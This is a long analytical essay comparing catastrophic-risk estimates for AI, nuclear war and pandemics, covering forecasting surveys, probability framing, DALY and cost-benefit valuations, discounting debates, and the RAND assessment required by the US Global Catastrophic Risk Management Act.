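Faster progress than expected should probably raise the odds of an AI catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. Alexander points out that most participants already expected AGI by 2100. He adds that when the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly hadn't changed their minds. The survey on AGI suggests a rough upper limit for this effect. If superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, and changed nothing else, their odds would rise about four-fold and still be below the specialists'.

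### Newer panels and surveys

In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study (Noetel, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. With practical safeguards, 5 still exceed 10% (University of Queensland, 2026).

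These odds look far higher than the tournament's because the study sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". An outcome counts if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or causes a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so fraud or cyberattacks could qualify through financial losses without killing anybody. The odds are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined probability is lower, but the study's figures can't be added up into an expected death toll.

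The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the early results, published in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast these will come. In 2026 the panel turned to the tournament's subject. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and from AI directly. Asking one panel repeatedly lets researchers see who revises their odds as AI advances, which a single tournament doesn't let them do.

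Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but take less of each person's time. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, asking about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. A world in which people survive but never regain control over their future would count in this survey but not in the tournament, so the survey's 5% and the specialists' 3% do not really conflict.

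### What individual estimates are worth

Prominent people often give much higher odds than these groups, and Anderson lists several examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century.

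The estimates also cover different events. "Really, really badly" could include a dictatorship or an economic collapse with no deaths, and Ord's category includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with the tournament's. A 10% chance per decade, if it stayed constant until 2100, would add up to about 54%, compared with 3% from the tournament's AI specialists. He may, however, think that most of the danger falls in the next ten years.

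People inside AI companies have some evidence that the 2022 participants lacked, since they see systems before release and know how well current safety methods work. This is a reason to take their concern seriously, but a weaker reason to trust a particular number, because a model's behavior in tests doesn't show how a conflict between AI systems and humanity would end. Their estimates could also be biased in either direction, because they have chosen to work on a technology they think could change the world, and executives have commercial and political reasons for how they talk about it.

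Such figures can involve little calculation, as Alexander's own estimate shows. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but lowered it to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results, calling this "the lowest I can make the mysterious-number-generating lobe of my brain go".

### Framing and very small probabilities

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. The institute also surveyed members of the public, and found that asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered their estimates by six orders of magnitude. A drop of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. People given a percentage scale tend to pick a number between 1 and 99, whereas odds like "1 in a million" are familiar from lotteries.

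Nobody had run this experiment on the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for them, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a weaker effect could still be large. If switching to odds lowered the AI specialists' 3% by only two orders of magnitude, the result would be 0.03%. By the rough arithmetic in the section on the Lancet Commission, that is too low for AI to reach the threshold for the commission's list.

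AI Impacts tested its wording more carefully. According to its *FAQ*, each respondent answered two of four versions of the question. Three versions gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. This consistency is reassuring, but if all four versions asked for percentages, it doesn't show whether a different answer scale would change the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that focusing on speculative scenarios distracts from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

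Framing has caused problems in LEAP too. One of its questions used a "metaprediction", in which people predict what a panel will later judge rather than what will happen. The institute's report handled the answers wrongly, and the institute corrected it after a reader noticed the error.

The method of combining answers also matters when they span several orders of magnitude. Suppose five forecasters give 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%:

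| Way of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds (Samotsvety's usual method) | about 0.16% |
| Median (the tournament's method) | 0.4% |
| Ordinary average | about 7% |

The highest result is more than 40 times the lowest. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest values are, so a few careless answers have little effect on it. But if we think each of the five results is equally likely to be right, we should use their ordinary average to calculate the expected loss. Using the median instead understates that loss, sometimes by a lot.

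Even a single forecaster may not settle on one number. One of Samotsvety's forecasters said they wavered between 0.2% and 20% for an AI disaster within ten years. Another combined a 40% chance of superhuman AI in ten years with a 70% chance of a million deaths in some year if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, the highest answer in the group. Writing out the steps doesn't make the estimates more certain, but it lets others see which step they disagree with.

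### Are such odds too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

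Forecasters can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do. For extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is informative about whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, which they ask others to trust because of their good track record.

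Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that no track record could show who is right about very unlikely events. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%. This cautious forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Their scores should reveal it eventually, but the calculation shows how long that would take:

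- Let ε be the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give, here 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events.
- With the logarithmic score, the average gap on those events is roughly ε, so the gap over all events is roughly ε².
- Chance variation in an average over *N* forecasts is about √(0.1/*N*). To detect the gap, this must be well below ε², so *N* has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts.
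- With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the gap shrinks to ε³ and *N* rises to about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The tournament has scored 38 questions so far. Its logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best by reporting the higher end of the range they consider plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts of extinction from AI may be far too high without anyone being able to tell.

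Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, has to justify doing so in terms that reasonable people can accept, and a guess doesn't meet that standard. They would still use forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects, that can be checked within a few years.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that forecasts make people accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Vague warnings can't be checked this way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for milestones, so the dispute is over whether people who predict milestones well also predict extinction well. The 2025 scoring supports their doubts, since accurate participants were no more or less worried than inaccurate ones. But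 it also counts against their view that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI specialists, at least on AI.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others' freedom, and for that reason they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger. This is a defensible political view, but it doesn't affect the size of the risk.

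Another reader raised a problem with the numbers themselves. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to stop them, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The tournament's odds already include whatever safeguards each forecaster expected. A low number could therefore come from someone who thinks AI is harmless or from someone who thinks it is very dangerous but expects governments to act in time, and these two people would give opposite advice about whether to act.

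The reply that refusing a number still implies one can be made precise. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and that the same money spent on ordinary health care would save 80,000 lives. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the safety measure saves more expected lives when:

0.1 × *p* × 800 million > 80,000, or *p* > 0.1%

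A government that turns the measure down is acting as if *p* were below 0.1%, unless it doubts that the measure would work or doesn't want to decide by expected deaths. It only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.1%. The superforecasters' 2.13% and the specialists' 12% are both well above that threshold, although Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the true figure could be below it, and that a measure that restricts people's freedom has drawbacks besides its price.

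Ranking AI against nuclear war by probability of catastrophe requires knowing whether *p* is higher for AI or for nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters and specialists gave opposite answers.

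## Extinction counted in DALYs and in money

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and on the reference life table they have between 55 and 60 years left on average. If everyone died at once, the loss would be:

8.2 billion × 55 to 60 years ≈ 450 to 490 billion DALYs

That is almost twice the 246 billion DALYs that the Lancet Commission forecasts from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. Dockrill equates the 246 billion to about 500 COVID-19 pandemics. One event can exceed 75 years of disease and injury because researchers assign all of a person's lost years to the year of death. An extinction in 2090 would add about 470 billion DALYs to that year, although most of the lost years would have come after 2100.

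### Extinction odds turned into DALYs

Anderson reports odds of extinction from AI of 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, which give expected losses of about 2 billion and 14 billion DALYs. The commission's total for nuclear conflict is 9.35 billion, so AI ranks below nuclear war with the superforecasters' odds and above it with the specialists'. The two losses are equal at an extinction probability of 2%.

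This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the commission. It gives an expected loss rather than amenable DALYs. The two are equal only if the best future has no risk of extinction and the worst has the probability the forecasters gave.

The same multiplication works for the other hazards in the 2022 tournament. This table uses 57 years per person, or 467 billion DALYs.

| Hazard | Expected DALYs from extinction, superforecasters | Expected DALYs from extinction, specialists |
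|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.9 billion | 14 billion |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.35 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.05 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Natural pathogens | 0.008 billion | 0.05 billion |

Both figures for nuclear weapons are far below 9.35 billion. Unless the commission used much higher odds of extinction, most of its nuclear total must come from wars that leave survivors. Comparing AI's extinction figure with that total therefore understates AI's relative burden, since AI could also cause disasters short of extinction.

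A rough correction is to add the tournament's odds of a catastrophe, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity and so causes at least 47 billion DALYs. Counting every catastrophe short of extinction at that minimum, the superforecasters' odds give about 2.7 billion DALYs for AI and 2.2 billion for nuclear weapons, and the specialists' odds give 18 billion and 6 billion. The superforecasters' ranking would reverse if nuclear catastrophes killed 13% of humanity on average instead of 10%.

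The figure of 57 years is also questionable, because the reference table is based on the lowest death rates seen anywhere. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that all Americans together have 14.6 billion life-years remaining, or about 44 each. They use actual American life expectancies, and Americans are older than the world average. At 44 years per person, extinction would amount to about 360 billion DALYs, and the AI specialists' 3% would come to 10.8 billion, only slightly above the figure for nuclear conflict.

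### What the count leaves out

A DALY total gives the last survivors no more weight than anyone else. A war that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people alive. Killing them too, at 57 DALYs each, would add 4.7 billion DALYs. That would raise the war's total by 1%, and it is about a fifth of the commission's figure for obesity.

People who are never born add nothing to a DALY total. If a virus made everyone permanently infertile and did nothing else, humanity would end within about a century, but nobody would die early, so the years of life lost would be zero. The only measured harm would be the years people lived with infertility, which the Global Burden of Disease study gives a disability weight of less than 0.01.

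Extinction also ends all later illness, so an analyst who compares whole futures has to decide whether to subtract the DALYs that illness would have caused. If everyone died in 2050, the loss would be about 467 billion DALYs, but the roughly 165 billion that the commission forecasts for the following fifty years would never occur, so the century's total would rise by only about 300 billion. At the specialists' 3%, this subtraction would lower the expected loss from about 14 billion DALYs to about 9 billion, slightly below the figure for nuclear conflict.

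Subtracting the avoided illness is hard to defend. Part of that illness would have affected people not yet born, so their avoided heart disease is counted as a benefit of extinction while the loss of the lives they would have lived is not counted at all.

### Do future people count?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. In DALYs, the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars.

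In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so a war that kills billions doesn't qualify if humanity eventually recovers, even after thousands of years.

Other philosophers deny that missing future lives are a loss in themselves. Jan Narveson held in the 1970s that we should make people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that extinction can't be unfair to people who never exist, and that causing it would be wrong because of the harm to people who do, such as early death and the trauma of knowing that humanity is about to end. Samuel Scheffler has argued that the living would lose much of what gives their work and projects meaning if they knew nobody would come after them. Finneron-Burns and Scheffler both see extinction as terrible, and worse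 than a count of deaths suggests, but only because of its effects on people who exist.

The philosopher John Broome argued that indifference to extra happy lives leads to a contradiction. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If having the child is exactly as good as having no child in both cases, then the two lives must be equally good, but one is better. Defenders can answer that having the child is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to having no child, but then it is unclear how to weigh it against anything else.

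Counting future people at full value creates a different problem, which Shulman and Thornley call overshooting. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice now. They describe governments cutting pensions and medical care, paying researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, and building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, all of which voters would reject.

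People's views on extinction vary with how the question is framed. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

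### Discounting and age weighting

In the early 1990s, Murray and his colleagues originally designed the DALY to value a healthy year differently depending on when it occurred and the age of the person living it.

They discounted future health at 3% a year, partly to avoid a paradox. Eradicating a disease helps every later generation, so without discounting the total benefit has no limit, and any chance of eradication would justify spending the entire health budget on it. This is the same overshooting problem, and it arises for smallpox as much as for AI.

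They also weighted years by age, using the formula 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age), because young adults and middle-aged people support children and old people. A year lived at age 2 counted as 0.31, a year at 25 as 1.52 and a year at 70 as 0.71. Critics such as the economist Sudhir Anand and the health researcher Kara Hanson objected that this made some people's health worth more than others'. The 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments after its leaders consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists.

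The commission's forecast of 246 billion DALYs must be undiscounted, because 75 years of losses at the 2023 level, discounted at 3% a year, would total only about 83 billion.

A discount rate would also shrink an extinction dramatically. Suppose it happened in 2080, 55 years after the start of the commission's period:

1. Each DALY lost in 2080 counts as 1 / 1.03^55, or about 0.20.
2. The 467 billion DALYs therefore count as about 92 billion.
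3. The lost years themselves stretch beyond 2080, and the old method discounted those too. For someone with 57 years left, they add up to about 27.
4. With both steps, the loss is 8.2 billion × 27 × 0.20, or about 44 billion DALYs, less than a tenth of the undiscounted figure.

Timing would then affect the ranking. A DALY lost in 2035 would count for almost four times as much as one lost in 2080. Someone who expects the danger from AI to peak in the next ten years would therefore rank it much higher than someone who expects it to peak late in the century, even if they agree on the total probability.

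Over longer periods, discounting gives future deaths almost no weight. At 3% a year, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than 400 deaths today. Parfit and Ord both reject discounting lives merely because they are later. The British government's Stern Review of climate change (2006) kept a rate of 0.1% a year, but only to allow for the possibility that humanity might not survive to benefit. Even that rate implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity ends within a century.

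### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

When governments decide on road barriers and pollution limits, they already use cost-benefit analysis, which values small reductions in the risk of death in money rather than DALYs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate it from surveys, the extra pay for dangerous jobs, and spending on products such as smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

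Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Over the next hundred years, Ord puts the risk at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%.
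2. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade.
3. Such an event would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1%, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
4. A set of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
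5. With 330 million Americans, that cut saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
6. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
7. The benefit comes at the end of the decade and the cost at the start. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate US regulators use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, and Americans already alive account for about 80% of the life-years saved. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, twenty times the cost.

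In the cautious version, the question is whether the average American should pay about $1,200 to remove a 1 in 1,800 chance of dying over the decade. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks like this one. The method would break down for the certain death of everyone, because 330 million lives at $7 million each come to $2,300 trillion, many times more than Americans own.

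The fourth step is the weakest. To justify the 0.1-point cut, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but whether it is low depends on the total risk. On the cautious figures, the measures break even if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of a 1.85% risk. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1% by 2100, or about 0.13% per decade, and the measures would have to remove nearly half of that to break even. The true share would be somewhat smaller, because events that kill 5 billion people are more likely than extinction.

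The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that prominent estimates of existential risk, including Ord's, rest on much less evidence than their influence would suggest. Shulman and Thornley accept that their figures involve judgement calls, but reply that the conclusion often requires only that the risk be above some low value. This reply works well for nuclear war, where they think it would be reckless to put the risk this century below 1%, but less well for AI, which they admit is the most speculative entry and which supplies more than half of their total.

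For pandemics, they have an argument that doesn't depend on such odds. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, a measure that cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the listed pandemic measures would cost. If such pandemics come once a century, the measure would have to remove a fifth of the risk. If they come more often, as in the simulated curve for respiratory pandemics, the cut would be easier to achieve.

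They give AI the highest probability of any risk on their list but only about 3% of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, because they think useful work on it costs little. About $300 billion goes to biological defence, including vaccines for the most dangerous virus families and a network to monitor waste water for unfamiliar pathogens. AI safety and nuclear risk get at most $10 billion each.

The price of a life also differs between countries, since it depends on what people can afford to pay. DALYs don't have this problem, because a lost year counts the same everywhere. Counting everyone, a 0.1-point cut in the risk would save 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each or about $1,400 per DALY. This is very cheap by the standards of American road safety, but charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for several thousand dollars, so a health minister in a poor country could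 accept the whole argument and still spend the money on nets.

Cost-benefit analysis also gives future people limited weight, by counting what living people would pay on their behalf. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a few survivors could live through a disaster and rebuild. Refuges save too few present lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans cared enough about humanity's survival to pay $5 a year each, the government would have $1.65 billion a year to build them.

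### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A cost-benefit calculation needs a finite answer, and in 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes it may not have one. He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies to any hazard with little data and no clear upper limit on the damage.

Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. In a common version, the harm from being left with a fraction *c* of your present consumption is 1/*c* − 1. Suppose that each tenfold drop in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before:

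| Share of consumption left | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 99 | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 999 | 0.0999 |

Each row adds about the same amount, and the table could go on forever, so the expected harm has no limit. If the probabilities fell a hundredfold at each step, the later rows would add almost nothing. The result therefore depends on how fast the probability falls in a range nobody has observed. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that having few observations is itself enough to produce the heavy tail, because an analyst who is unsure how variable the world is must allow for extreme outcomes.

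The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions, since it needs both a heavy tail and a harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as crossing a road to buy a newspaper, so they don't behave as if death were infinitely bad. Weitzman himself put a limit on the harm, linked to the value of a statistical life, and found that the result depended heavily on the limit he chose.

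At the present population, an event can't cause more than about 470 billion DALYs. Heavy tails can therefore raise the expected total severalfold, as they do for pandemics, but can't make it infinite. The 470 billion limit exists only because DALYs exclude people not yet born. Without it, the hazard with the fewest observations would tend to have the largest expected total, which would rank AI above nuclear war and nuclear war above pandemics largely because we know least about AI.

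### Pricing the next million years

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), an article in the journal *Risks* by economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, doesn't discount the value of future people in its main calculation. It assumes that without human-made risks, humanity would last another 1.6 million years, which is the total lifespan of *Homo erectus* minus the 200,000 years our species has already existed. It then estimates the gain from halving all human-made extinction risk from 2026 to 2125, after which the risk returns to its old level.

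The economists take the yearly risk from statements by well-known scientists and other writers. For example, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance of extinction this century implies a risk of about 0.8% a year. Across their range of 0.07% to 1.5% a year, humanity gains between 35 and 49 expected years. With a steady population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion life-years, close to the loss if everyone alive today died.

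The article values each life-year at average world income, about $13,000. It gives the total as $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in another. Multiplying 296 billion life-years by $13,000 gives about $3,900 trillion, so the higher range is closer to the stated method. The article also puts the yearly benefit at 18.8% to 26.2% of world income, but its formula multiplies one year's world income by 35 to 49 extra years, which spread over a century is 35% to 49% of income each year.

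At any discount rate above 0.0001% a year, some of the model's results are negative, which would mean that lowering the risk of extinction does harm. Population growth above 0.1% a year makes the life-years infinite. The main result therefore depends on the assumption that world population and income stay level for over a million years.

The article doesn't split its total between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, so it can't be used to rank them. It cites an Australian study by Graham and colleagues that estimates Australia's losses from two of them, at $4.45 billion for pandemics and $3.58 billion for nuclear war.

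### Thorstad's objection and the time of perils

It is odd that the gain is so small. If humanity could last 1.6 million years, halving the risk of extinction for a century might be expected to save thousands of years, not 49. The reason is that the model assumes the danger never goes away. If *R* is the yearly risk, the gain in expected years is approximately:

(1 − e^(−50*R*)) / *R*

This can never exceed 50. When the risk is high, halving it for a century helps a lot, but humanity soon dies out anyway. When the risk is low, humanity has a long future, but there is little risk to remove.

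Thorstad had made this point in general form in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If every century has the same risk and the same value, then removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* times the value of one century, whatever the risk is. For example, halving the risk is worth half the value of a century. He argues that people who stress how dangerous the world is unintentionally give a reason to think that there is less future to save. In a later paper he adds that calculations of enormous future value often leave out the risks that remain after a particular danger has passed, and assume populations far larger than demographers have reason to expect.

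The usual reply, which Parfit and Ord both support, is that we live in a time of perils, when the risk is unusually high but will fall steeply if we survive. Suppose the risk is 17% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survived this century, it could expect to last about 1,000 more. Halving this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 8.5 percentage points, which would be worth about 85 centuries, 170 times as much as in the constant-risk model.

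Thorstad answers that the fall in risk has to be very steep and very lasting to have this effect, and that nobody has given good grounds to expect it. People have suggested that settling other planets would spread the risk, that humanity will grow wiser, or that an advanced AI system could keep the peace. Settling other planets wouldn't protect people from a hostile AI system that could follow them there. The claim that humanity will grow wiser is only a hope, and the AI suggestion depends on humanity first surviving the arrival of advanced AI, which many people think is the largest hazard.

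Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because most of the people they count are already alive. The dispute does affect how much more dangerous AI is than nuclear war, though. Ord estimates a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If each would kill 5 billion people, AI is twice as large a danger to people now alive. But Ord gives nuclear war only about a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential this century, so for anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, AI is a hundred times as large a danger. Shulman and Thornley add that nuclear war raises existential risk indirectly, because a war that humanity survived would leave it more exposed to other dangers.

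## The United States assessment of six catastrophic risks

Cost-benefit arguments about catastrophes need a probability for each hazard. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to estimate such probabilities. *Global Existential Risks* (2024), an article on the results in The Honest Broker, describes the vote as bipartisan. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) are responsible for the work and must consult more than a dozen other departments and agencies.

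### What the Act requires

Under the provisions in the U.S. Code, the Secretary had to report to Congress within a year and must do so again every ten years. Each report has to include:

- expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences;
- similar estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
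- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years.

The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This definition sets no minimum death toll, whereas the 2022 forecasting tournament counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

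The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a government-funded centre run by the research organisation RAND. RAND announced the result in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October, ten months after the legal deadline. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

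The Act lists the other five hazards but doesn't mention AI by name. It adds threats from "emerging technologies", which Willis and colleagues took to mean AI and synthetic biology. They put synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics, so a virus designed with an AI system counts mainly as a pandemic. The Lancet Commission counts the same virus as malicious AI.

Willis and colleagues also had to decide what makes an event catastrophic. A paper submitted to the United Nations disaster office suggests a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet civilisation carries on. They infer that "catastrophic" is meant for new events, and use the threshold as one measure among several. The Lancet Commission took the opposite view when it listed smoking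 and obesity alongside nuclear war.

### Four kinds of consequence

Willis and colleagues did not survey experts or build a model of their own. They searched research databases for unclassified work on each hazard and summarised it under common headings. They considered four kinds of consequence:

- **Mortality**, in bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability**, by severity, area and duration.
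- **Societal instability**, meaning economic losses and failures of government.
- **Reduced human capability**, meaning the loss of things such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

The assessment includes the last three categories because an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought civil society to a halt. DALYs would miss most of that damage. But the four categories have no common unit, so nobody can add them up. A reader can rank one hazard as worse than another without weighing the categories against each other only if it is at least as bad in every category.

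### Which hazards have a numerical likelihood

Willis and colleagues give firm rates only for the two hazards with a geological or astronomical record. The table's last column converts those rates into the chance of at least one event in 30 years, the period specified in the Act.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, which could devastate a city | Once in 100 years | 26% |
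| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, which could devastate a country | Once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres wide, with global effects | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% this century | Not given |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Not given |
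| Pandemic | No figure in the summary | Not given |
| AI catastrophe | No figure | Not given |

The Act also requires an estimate of the total risk. The summary states that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade, but it gives no number.

Willis and colleagues devote a section to why they do not focus on probabilities. For several hazards, the evidence is so thin that they would have low confidence in a probability from any source, including a structured survey of experts. They also think that one number per hazard would hide more information than it gave, because the evidence on asteroids is so different from that on AI. They prefer to describe how each disaster could unfold, which shows where someone could intervene.

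The assessment warns that low confidence is different from low probability. Low confidence in an account of how a catastrophe would unfold means that new evidence could easily change that account. An empty cell in the table therefore does not indicate a small risk.

### AI, pandemics and nuclear war side by side

| | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main consequences | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without power over decisions | Deaths and illness, then economic and social disruption | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones |
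| Likelihood in the summary | Deeply uncertain | Human behaviour raises it; science could reduce the severity | Negligible to over 80% this century |
| Figures in the chapter | Survey medians of 2% to 5% for an extremely bad outcome | A pandemic like COVID-19 every 25 to 50 years | A catastrophe by 2050: 0.83% (superforecasters) or 3.4% (specialists) |
| Next ten years | Increasing, by an uncertain amount | Increasing | Increasing |
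| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and attacks | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |

Willis and colleagues base their pandemic estimate on the century between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. They assume that travel and contact with wild animals will make such pandemics two to four times as frequent, which implies a yearly rate of 2% to 4% and a 45% to 71% chance of at least one within 30 years. The yearly rate is close to the 4.2% that Madhav and colleagues' simulation gives for a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths, but two events are much weaker evidence than a simulation based on many outbreaks.

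For laboratory accidents, they cite an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide, or 0.5% to 21% over 30 years. They give no estimate of their own for deliberate attacks, because they think a possible attacker's intentions are much harder to assess than the technical means. They doubt that the risk of a deliberate pandemic will exceed that of a natural one in the next decade, but expect the two to become roughly equal later in the century.

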